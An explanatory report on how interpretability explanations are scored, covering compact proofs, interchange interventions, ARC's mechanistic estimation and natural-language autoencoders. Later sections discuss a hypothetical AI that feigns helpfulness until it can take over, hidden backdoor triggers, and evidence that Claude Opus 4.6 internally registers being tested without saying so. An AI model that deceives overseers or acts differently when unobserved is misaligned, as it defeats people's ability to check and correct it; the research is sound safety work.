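The most relevant evidence on Langevin sampling concerns whether it damages separate mechanisms independently. Adam and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with different input symbols for the two tasks. They sampled weights near the trained ones and recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 inputs varied from sample to sample. The losses on two inputs should rise and fall together if the inputs rely on the same weights, and be uncorrelated if they rely on entirely separate weights.

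Losses on two inputs from the same task often varied together, while those on an addition and a division were almost unrelated. The inputs formed two clear clusters, one for each task, and a small third cluster for dividing zero. This suggests that the sampling noise affects at least some mechanisms separately, although Adam and colleagues don't know the network's workings well enough to confirm that the two tasks use separate weights. It also gives some support to the worry about fragile circuits, since a sample that damages addition may leave division intact.

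Other work uses sampling to study attention heads. *Structural Inference* (2025) measures a head's susceptibility, which is how the loss associated with that head responds to a change in the data. *Patterning* (2026) isolates a component's contribution by varying its weights while freezing all the others. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computes susceptibilities for 780,000 pieces of text from 13 sources, including code, legal documents and scientific papers. All three papers average over samples to describe the trained network. Vaintrob instead proposes treating a sample as a network in its own right and running a circuit experiment on it.

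No known published experiment carries out the full recipe. Chen and Murfet wrote in 2025 that the effect of varying the temperature had not yet been well studied, except to find settings that work, and they credited Vaintrob with emphasising that it might be important. Vaintrob says it isn't obvious that sampling is a very good way to vary precision, and he expects better measures to exist in many contexts.

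A first attempt could use the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Researchers would use Langevin sampling to draw several sets of weights at each of a few chosen losses, run the circuit alone in each one, and plot the explained-loss curve. Repeating the test with plain noise at the same losses would show whether Langevin sampling preserves the circuit better than noise does.

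## Precision measured by proofs, interventions and estimates

The measures described so far all involve running an altered network and averaging its loss or task score. Researchers have also proposed three that work differently. One grades an interpretation by the accuracy it helps to prove. Another measures how often the network and a simpler algorithm respond the same way to matched changes. A third compares estimates based on a network's structure with estimates from random sampling.

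### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an interpretation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They judge the result by the tightness of the bound, which is the bound divided by the true accuracy, and by the length of the proof, which is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound from the network's weights. A good interpretation should allow a short proof of a tight bound.

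Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program takes the weights and returns a number b, and the argument shows that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are.

Two extreme proofs of a network's accuracy need no interpretation. The first states that the accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work to prove. The second runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of compute. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross explained to Filan that one can also check only some of the inputs. Checking half of them, for example, can certify an accuracy of up to 50%. Without an understanding of the network, the certified accuracy grows only in proportion to the compute. An interpretation is useful if it gives a better bound for the same compute.

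The team tested this on 151 small transformers, trained from different random seeds to pick the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no perceptron layers. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

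| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. Gross said this takes about a minute, but the same proof for a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers would take roughly as long as training GPT-4, because each extra number multiplies the number of sequences by 64.

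The cubic proof relies on the head averaging the contributions of the numbers it attends to. The worst case therefore occurs when the sequence contains only its largest number, its last number and at most one other value. For the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, it is enough to check sequences made from 40, 25 and either 12 or 7. If the network gets all of those right, it must get the original right too. The proof is called cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. With the same 34 million operations, a proof that used no understanding of the network would certify an accuracy of only about 0.00002%.

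The sub-cubic proof also uses the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. The researcher can then group all the numbers well below the largest one and assume the most harmful of them. This takes a sixteenth of the cubic proof's compute, but the pessimistic assumption lowers the bound.

### How noise loosens the bound

The gap between 70.2% and 99.92% comes from what the researcher can't rule out, not from the network failing on 30% of sequences. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a pessimal ablation, in which the unexplained parts of the network take whatever values would do the most harm.

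Suppose 100 unexplained terms each raise or lower the right answer's lead by 0.01. If their signs are random, together they typically change the lead by about 0.1, which is not enough to change the answer if the lead is 0.5. But a proof has to cover the case where all 100 lower the lead, which would reduce it by 1.0 and make the answer wrong. Ruling out that case may take as much work as running the network.

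The attention head's strongest pattern, a preference for larger numbers, was about 620 times as strong as the next, so the interpretation was almost exactly right. Approximating the attention matrix by this one pattern caused only a small error. To save compute, the team also tried approximating the separate matrices that multiply together to form it. Assuming the worst combination of their errors gave an error limit orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

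A low bound can also reflect a poor proof technique. Besides the attention head, the network has a direct path that carries the last number to the output and has almost no effect. For the same interpretation and about the same compute, one method of bounding that effect certified an accuracy of 0.0003%, while a better one certified 63.3%.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, regardless of how researchers found it. Noise is the main obstacle to doing this with larger networks. Gross told Filan that his collaborators were trying to fine-tune away noise that serves no purpose. Noise from circuits that do useful work elsewhere is harder to deal with, because removing it would damage the network.

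He also hopes to build proofs from crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of several layers at once. Such a proof would start with the loss implied by the crosscoder's features, then bound how far the real network's loss could differ from it. The bound is useful only if checking it takes little compute, but the time spent training the crosscoder doesn't count towards the length of the proof.

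### Matched interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) compares a network with a simpler algorithm by making corresponding changes to both. The researcher first needs an alignment, which specifies the part of the network that corresponds to each variable in the algorithm.

In the main example, the input is two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one pair matches. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

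Suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In a second input, square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "false". If we run the algorithm on the base input but replace its result for the second pair with the result from the other input, both results are "match" and the answer changes to "true".

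The researcher makes the same change in the network by copying over the activations aligned with that verdict. If the interpretation is right, the network should also answer "true", even though it answers "false" to both inputs without the change. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, and it passed every test, including the 531,441 that replace both verdicts. The algorithm was not apparent from the weights of a network trained on the same task. In earlier work, the group had found it in that network by learning a rotation of the activations, so that each verdict corresponded to certain directions rather than particular neurons.

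Their general measure of disagreement is

S over i ∼ P of d(τ(Nᵢ), Aᵢ).

Nᵢ is the network's state after intervention i, τ translates that state into the algorithm's variables, and Aᵢ is the algorithm's state after the matching intervention. The researcher chooses the distance d, the distribution P of interventions, and the statistic S, such as the average, that summarises the results.

Suppose a system adds whole numbers, and the proposed algorithm rounds each number down to a multiple of 10 before adding. For 17 + 25, the system gives 42, which rounds down to 40, while the algorithm gives 10 + 20 = 30. The two rounded results differ by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and agree otherwise. If all last digits are equally likely, they differ for 45% of pairs, so the average disagreement is 4.5.

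The main weakness of this scale is that the score depends heavily on these choices. In the addition example, the same algorithm has an average disagreement of 4.5, a maximum disagreement of 10, and an exact agreement rate of 55%.

The choice of interventions can matter even more. Suppose a researcher aligns the verdict on the second pair with neurons that encode whether that pair matches but don't affect the output. Replacing their activations doesn't change the output, so the alignment passes a test only when both inputs have the same verdict on that pair. With three equally common shapes, a pair matches a third of the time, so two random inputs have the same verdict in 5/9 of cases and the mistaken alignment scores 56%. It scores 0% if the researcher tests only inputs with different verdicts, and 100% if the two inputs are always identical, because the test then checks only whether the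 network solves the task.

An intervention accuracy should therefore be reported with the set of interventions used, just as a fraction of loss recovered should be reported with its baseline. Geiger and colleagues defend this flexibility, arguing that the right measure depends on how the interpretation will be used. An interpretation used for safety, for example, might need to be perfect on some kinds of input but only approximate on others. Their framework also includes KL divergence and causal scrubbing as special cases. It allows for a cutoff between good and bad approximations, which the researcher has to choose.

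### Estimates that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, asks whether knowledge of a network's structure can be used to predict its average output. Its 2025 essay *Competing with sampling* sets out a standard for such predictions. The usual way to estimate the average is to run the network on N random inputs and take the mean of the outputs. The mean squared error of this estimate is the output's variance divided by N.

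If a network's output has a variance of 1, estimating its average from 10,000 samples gives a mean squared error of 0.0001. An estimate based on the network's structure meets the standard if its mean squared error is no higher and it uses no more compute than 10,000 runs, up to a constant factor. If the output is a loss, this tests how well the average loss can be predicted from the structure.

For example, suppose an artificial neuron receives a normally distributed input with mean 0 and variance 1, and outputs the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A formula gives its average output exactly, as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

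ARC gives the example of a logical circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple calculation suggests 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. But if only the first ten bits affect the output, a researcher who knows this can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the compute.

ARC calls estimates of this kind mechanistic. A mechanistic method may run the network on some inputs, but it can't assume that the remaining inputs behave similarly unless something in the structure supports that. An explanation could also produce an accurate estimate by just stating the average. To prevent this, ARC requires a single explanation to give accurate estimates across many randomly chosen versions of the question, with a length at most proportional to the network's size.

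The explanation doesn't have to make sense to people. ARC expects it might be as large as the network and just as hard to read. *Low probability estimation* presents the standard as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the proposal is incomplete.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, ARC reported methods that matched sampling on several mathematical problems with random components, such as estimating how much of a sphere satisfies a set of random conditions. ARC's 2026 follow-up, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, describes a general approach that alternates between calculating one step exactly and simplifying the result.

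*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to multilayer perceptrons with random weights. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. At each layer it keeps the means and covariances of the activations and, in the more precise versions, higher-order statistics that measure departures from a normal distribution. In theory, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, the best version needs less compute than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

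In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error at equal compute with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Compute is measured here in arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the methods often take longer than sampling in practice because the team hadn't optimised the code.

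The advantage is largest for rare events. If an event has probability p, estimating it from N samples has a mean squared error of about p/N, while always guessing zero has a squared error of p², so sampling is worse than guessing zero when p is below 1/N. Wu and colleagues compared their method with 5,695 samples, which puts this limit at about 0.00018. Their method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower.

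In June 2026, ARC announced a public contest to improve on these methods. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithm not to sample. The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The results so far come from jamesrahenry's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), an unofficial survey by a contestant, written with help from a language model. When it appeared on 18 August, the organisers had not announced the results on held-out networks.

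By that account, the best published entries ran the networks on carefully spaced sets of inputs. A new mechanistic method had 7.94 times the squared error of one such set. It also did worse than plain random sampling on the contest's main score, which multiplies squared error by a factor for the compute used. Lower scores are better, and the mechanistic method scored 1.65 millionths, compared with about 0.65 millionths for random sampling.

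The survey also reports an experiment in which a contestant supplied the exact averages and covariances at every layer. This would have scored 0.055 millionths, ahead of the published sampling entries. Averages and covariances therefore contain enough information to beat sampling on these networks, but nobody has published a way to calculate them accurately with little enough computation.

The contest's second phase is open for entries until 17 October 2026. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specifies networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their methods depends on the ratio of depth to width. That ratio is an eighth of what it was in the first phase, so mechanistic methods should do better this time.

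The main weakness for interpretability is that these networks are untrained, with random weights. Training can make particular higher-order statistics important, and the current methods would miss them. ARC hopes to record which ones matter as training proceeds. By late 2025 it had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer.

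### What each scale can certify

A loss score averages over a sample, so it can't rule out failures that the sample missed. Suppose one of Gross and colleagues' networks gives the right answer on 10,000 random sequences. The 95% upper limit on its error rate is then about 0.03%, so it could still be wrong on up to about 5,000 of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The cubic proof gives certainty about specific sequences, but it leaves nearly 800,000 uncertified, even though the network gets almost all of them right.

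A proof also doesn't require trust in whoever produced the interpretation. Gross sees this as an advantage if AI systems start doing the interpreting, since a system could write plausible but wrong descriptions of neurons, while a short proof of a tight bound would be hard to fake.

Matched interventions test whether each part of a network has the role the interpretation gives it. On the task with pairs of shapes, a table of all 81 answers has the same loss as the algorithm that compares two verdicts. The table has no verdicts to replace, so interventions can show whether a network resembles the table or the algorithm. Causal scrubbing also tests roles, but its swaps should all leave the right answer unchanged, while interchange interventions also check that the network's answer changes when the algorithm's does. Geiger and colleagues could test every intervention on their tiny network, but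 on a language model a researcher can test only a sample.

Estimates based on structure can cover events too rare to sample in practice. In one of ARC's examples, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the chance of all three together, while estimating each condition separately takes about three million. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent, so it is not a guarantee. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

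## What a good loss score leaves unexplained

An explanation can recover nearly all of a model's loss without giving anyone a good understanding of the model. It may miss what the model does on rare inputs, describe a different algorithm that produces the same outputs, or rely on parts that nobody can interpret.

### Behaviour on rare inputs

If an explanation is wrong about a share p of the text, and its loss there is D nats higher than the model's, the average loss rises by only pD. The table applies this to the earlier example of a model with a loss of 2.0 nats and a baseline of 5.7, assuming the explanation matches the model exactly on ordinary text and is 10 nats worse on the rare text. The compute equivalents use Hoffmann and colleagues' constants.

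| Share of text the explanation gets wrong | Rise in average loss (nats) | Fraction recovered | Compute equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 99.73% | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 99.97% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 99.9997% | 99.98% |

A gap of 10 nats is large, because it means the model assigned the actual token about 22,000 times the probability that the explanation did. The gap would have to be 10,000 nats for text that makes up one token in a million to raise the average loss by 0.01 nats. A requirement of 99.9% recovery allows a rise of 0.0037 nats, so an explanation could meet it with a gap of 10 nats on one token in 2,700.

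Vojta Kovarik, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the fraction of loss recovered is unfit for detecting a dangerous AI. A superintelligent AI could pretend to be a helpful assistant and act exactly like one except in situations where it could take over the world. The explanation "this system behaves as a helpful assistant" would account for 100% of the loss on any data without such a situation, yet using the system would be catastrophic. Because nobody can tell in advance which inputs matter, Kovarik concludes that the explanation would have to account for all the loss on all possible inputs.

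He allows one exception, which is when people run the explanation instead of the AI. They then get the assistant without the hidden behaviour. But published explanations have low compute equivalents, so with current methods people would also get a much weaker model.

The explanation in Kovarik's example, "It behaves as a helpful assistant", would be hard to score in practice because it doesn't predict any tokens until someone supplies a program that writes what a helpful assistant would write. Nobody can write that program by hand, and using another language model instead would leave a second network to explain.

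One reply to Kovarik argued that recovering a large share of the loss with an explanation people can understand is hard, so doing it would be impressive, at least on tasks for which nobody already knows a good algorithm. The score can therefore track research progress even if it can't certify that an AI is safe. Kovarik agreed and revised his claim that the measure is bad, saying instead that it isn't enough for guarantees.

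The same discussion included the bolder claim that if people can understand an explanation that recovers 99.9% of the loss on the training data, and a test such as causal scrubbing confirms that it matches the network's parts, they probably understand almost everything interesting that the network learned in training. A deceptive AI would presumably reason about its situation on a fairly large share of inputs, so an explanation this good would have to include the mechanism for that reasoning.

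Whether an explanation that leaves out the reasoning can meet the 99.9% target depends on how much the reasoning affects the output. Suppose leaving it out raises the loss by 0.5 nats on 1% of tokens. The average loss then rises by 0.005 nats, and the explanation misses the target. If the same increase occurs on only one token in 10,000, the average loss rises by 0.00005 nats and the explanation passes.

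An AI might also check for a chance to take over and find none on any test input. Replacing the check's result on one test input with its result on another changes nothing, so causal scrubbing would count the check as irrelevant. The reply works better for an AI that is helpful only because it has worked out that helpfulness serves its aims. That reasoning produces the AI's ordinary behaviour, so an explanation can't predict the behaviour without including the reasoning or something equivalent.

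The commenter who made the 99.9% claim accepted that the missing 0.1% could still be fatal. A backdoor, which is a response someone has hidden in the network, could also be fatal because it has no effect until a secret trigger appears.

### Different algorithms for the same function

Two algorithms can also give the same output on every input, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. Causal scrubbing swaps activations inside the network, so it can sometimes tell them apart, depending on how detailed the hypothesis is.

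A good loss score may not show which algorithm a network uses. Suppose a hypothesis treats the whole network as one node that sorts a list. It would pass the test whether the network used merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves, or quicksort, which picks one number, separates the rest into smaller and larger numbers, and sorts each group.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the network uses merge sort and that a certain node holds the sorted first half of the list. The network actually uses quicksort, and the node holds the numbers smaller than the first one. To test the hypothesis on the list 4, 9, 6, 1, causal scrubbing can replace the node's activation with its activation on the list 9, 4, 2, 7, because the first half of both lists is 4, 9 when sorted. But the node holds 4, 2 and 7 on the second list, and it should hold only 1 on the first. The replacement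 makes the network's output wrong, and the rise in loss counts against the hypothesis.

The researchers who found cancelling errors in causal scrubbing also ran a test of this kind. They built an artificial network that adds four digits from left to right, then tested hypotheses that it adds them in each of the 24 possible orders. Although every order gives the same total, only the correct order and the one that swaps the first two digits had a loss of zero. The loss generally grew as more of the claimed steps were wrong.

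In another of their examples, the network checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y, and the hypothesis is that it checks whether x is greater than y. The two checks are equivalent for the whole numbers from 1 to 9 used in the test, so the hypothesis passes with no loss. They can differ on other inputs. If x is 2 and y is −3, then x is greater than y, but 1/2 is not less than −1/3. The researchers warn that an interpretation should reassure us only as much as the most malicious algorithm consistent with it would.

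The more detailed a hypothesis is, the fewer algorithms fit it. Few fit a claim about every neuron, while "it behaves as a helpful assistant" fits both an honest assistant and Kovarik's impostor. But a more detailed hypothesis also scores lower if any detail is slightly wrong, as happened with Redwood's bracket checker, so comparing scores alone favours vague hypotheses.

The problem also affects methods that explain a network through a substitute. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses transcoders that imitate a language model with more readable parts. A transcoder whose outputs match the model's may still compute them differently. Researchers can test for this by intervening on the original model. In an Anthropic experiment that Šekrst and Geld take as their benchmark, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing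 Dallas. When researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A wrong account of the computation would tend to predict changes that don't occur. Šekrst and Geld add that the features still come from the transcoder, so the experiment reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Replacing features with written descriptions

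OpenAI's autoencoder would have recovered just as much of GPT-4's loss even if people couldn't understand any of its features. To test whether people can understand them, researchers can replace the features with written descriptions and measure the loss again.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on a single layer of Pythia 160M:

1. They trained a transcoder to imitate the perceptron in the sixth layer. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at each token.
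2. A language model read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a one-sentence description of the pattern.
3. Llama 3 8B read each description alongside a new passage and rated how strongly the feature should respond to the last token.
4. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings so that each feature was active about as often, and as strongly, as the real one. They kept the 32 highest.
5. The transcoder's own output weights turned these 32 values into the layer's output, and the rest of the model ran as usual.

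The descriptions only had to predict when each feature was active. The effect of an active feature still came from learned weights that nobody had described.

On the test passages, the original model had a loss of 3.19 nats. The transcoder alone raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. With written descriptions for all the features, the loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on 10 to 15% of the data. Setting the perceptron's output to zero gave about the same loss, so the untouched layers account for nearly all of that score. Measured against the zeroed perceptron as a baseline, the descriptions would recover close to none of the loss, even though 10 to 15% sounds comparable to the 10% of training compute that OpenAI's autoencoder recovered in GPT-4.

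Describing only some of the features didn't help much. When Paulo and Belrose picked the features at random instead of starting with the best-described ones, the loss rose more than when they zeroed the perceptron. Without the rescaling in step 4, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

The main fault was that the descriptions were too broad. Llama correctly recognised around 80% of the inactive features at a token, so it wrongly switched on about 6,500. Even at 99%, it would have wrongly switched on more than 300, ten times the number that should be active. The rescaling removed most of the wrongly activated features but also switched off many that Llama had identified correctly.

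Poor rescaling accounts for some of the damage. When Paulo and Belrose used the empirical distribution of activations as the target, the rewritten layer did better than a deleted one. They expect that calibrating on 100,000 passages would also help, but using 10,000 had already taken 327 million predictions. They also suggest writing descriptions from pairs of very similar features to emphasize how they differ.

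EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, found the same weakness in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a larger model from Google. About 50 of the autoencoder's 131,000 features are active at a time. A Llama model using the descriptions identified fewer than half of the active features and correctly ruled out 90% of the rest, which left 13,000 false alarms. Producing coherent text would require ruling out about 99.9% of the inactive features. Using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion raised the share of active features identified only from 42% to 44%. Telling the smaller model how reliable each description was raised its share to 58%. Even for features known to be active, the predicted strengths correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the real ones.

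An interpretation written as a computer program can be more exact than one written in sentences. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes an attempt to replace the attention patterns of language models, which determine the earlier tokens each head draws on, with short programs. The effect was measured by the rise in perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. Perplexity rose less than when the heads were pruned, and the difference grew as more heads were replaced. But the heads whose patterns the programs matched best were largely ones that the model hardly needs, so the first replacements are weak evidence of understanding, and the programs' advantage over pruning came from the later ones.

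### Text that reconstructs an activation

Anthropic researchers have since trained language models to write the descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other turns the text back into an activation. The team trained both copies to make the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original.

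The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance, where 0% is the score for always guessing the average activation. This score is based on activations rather than predictions, so converting it into a fraction of loss recovered requires running the model on the rebuilt activations.

An experiment with a poem comes close to doing that. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally rhymes with "rabbit", and the text describing its activation at the end of the line mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text and rebuilt the activation from both versions. When they added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation, the new rhyme appeared about half the time. When they replaced the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change. The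 same replacement did work on the smaller Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The text therefore captures something the model uses, but in Opus 4.6 the activation rebuilt from it couldn't replace the original.

The text can also contain errors that don't show up in the reconstruction score. It made false claims about the passage at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true.

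Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies an activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. If the text simply repeated the input, the second copy could recompute the activation almost perfectly, but the reader would learn nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the texts do quote some of the input, although the texts are too short to repeat long passages in full.

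The researchers' own tests suggest that the two copies don't communicate in a private code. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its paragraphs or translating it into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. The texts have also been useful despite their errors. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English question in Russian, the texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not. The researchers recommend reading the texts for recurring themes and checking the findings by other methods.

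### Losses on single inputs

Comparing losses one input at a time would reveal many errors that cancel out in an average. In another artificial example from the study of cancelling errors, a network adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the network ignores it. Causal scrubbing replaces the last number at random. The network's error becomes 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. But the average size of the change in error is 1, which shows that the network does use the last number.

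Individual losses also make rare failures easier to find. If a kind of document appears once in a million, a researcher needs about 3 million documents for a 95% chance of including one, or 3 billion tokens if each document has 1,000. An explanation that is off by 10 nats on every token of that document will stand out. Detecting the resulting rise of 0.00001 nats in the average would take about 70 billion independent tokens, assuming the same paired variance of 0.9 as earlier. This calculation applies only if the test data includes that kind of document.

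Single-input scores, like KL divergence, have the drawback of penalising an explanation for leaving out noise. One of the researchers who developed causal scrubbing has defended averages because an explanation may not need the noise to predict whether the network will do well on new data. A researcher who compares individual losses has to decide which differences matter, and may have to inspect them by hand.

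### Searching for the worst case

A stricter version of causal scrubbing would search for damaging swaps instead of drawing them at random. If a hypothesis is true, every swap it permits should be harmless, so it is fair to judge the hypothesis by the permitted swaps that do the most damage. A researcher could let an opponent add claims to the hypothesis and test the combination, or could look for the most damaging replacement at each node. The researchers who studied cancelling errors think that scoring the worst experiment instead of the average would have caught their main examples.

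They also expect the worst case to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. One bad swap can ruin the score of an explanation that is nearly right, and the result depends on how hard the researcher searches, as it did for Goodfire's decomposition.

Researchers can also search for inputs on which the explanation and the model disagree most. This addresses Kovarik's argument more directly, but a search can easily miss a secret trigger ten tokens long, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of that length. Only a proof could rule out such a trigger, and proofs are so far practical only for tiny networks.

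### Targeted tests and new data

If researchers know which behaviour they care about, they can set a separate target for it. Suppose the behaviour occurs on one input in a million, and they build a test set where it occurs on half the inputs. An explanation whose loss is 10 nats too high on only those inputs has an average loss 5 nats too high on the new test set, compared with 0.00001 nats on the original data.

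In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built targeted tests for the texts that these autoencoders write. One test gives Qwen3-8B, an open language model, 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then a final question with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen gets the final question wrong, the researchers remove that mark and see whether its answer changes. A second language model judges from the autoencoder's text whether the mark misled Qwen, so the text has to reveal why Qwen made its mistake and not just describe the questions.

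All the test scores improved early in training, but some then stalled or fell while reconstruction kept improving. As training continued, the texts revealed less about how Qwen solved mathematical problems and which historical period a passage came from. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information may help reconstruction little, so the autoencoder replaces it with details that help more. Scores on the misleading-mark test stopped improving early, perhaps because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

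They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the claims considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout made the texts vague and full of hedges.

Targeted tests take work to build and don't always carry over to other models. The historical-period test is useful for Qwen3-8B because the model answers poorly when it reads the passage itself. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 can name the period from the passage, so the autoencoder has little hidden knowledge to reveal. Results from another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, on whether a model knows it has invented a fact, varied too much between training runs to be used for comparing autoencoders. Targeted tests also cover only the behaviours that someone has thought of.

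Testing on new kinds of data requires less foresight. Including negative numbers would separate the two hypotheses about 1/x and 1/y. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* also tests the programs on multiple-choice reasoning tasks outside the original data. But the new data has to differ from the old in a way that matters, and researchers can't always arrange that safely. For example, they can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world, so they have to simulate one, and the model may recognise the simulation.

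Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in Opus 4.6. They checked whether the autoencoder's text mentioned a test for any of 50 random tokens from each transcript. It did in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested in its own output. Šekrst and Geld object that the activations might track artificial wording or familiar formatting instead of a belief about being tested. But a network that can tell tests from real use could still behave differently in the two. More realistic tests may reduce the problem. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests, the share of transcripts with such signs fell or stayed the same on all of them.
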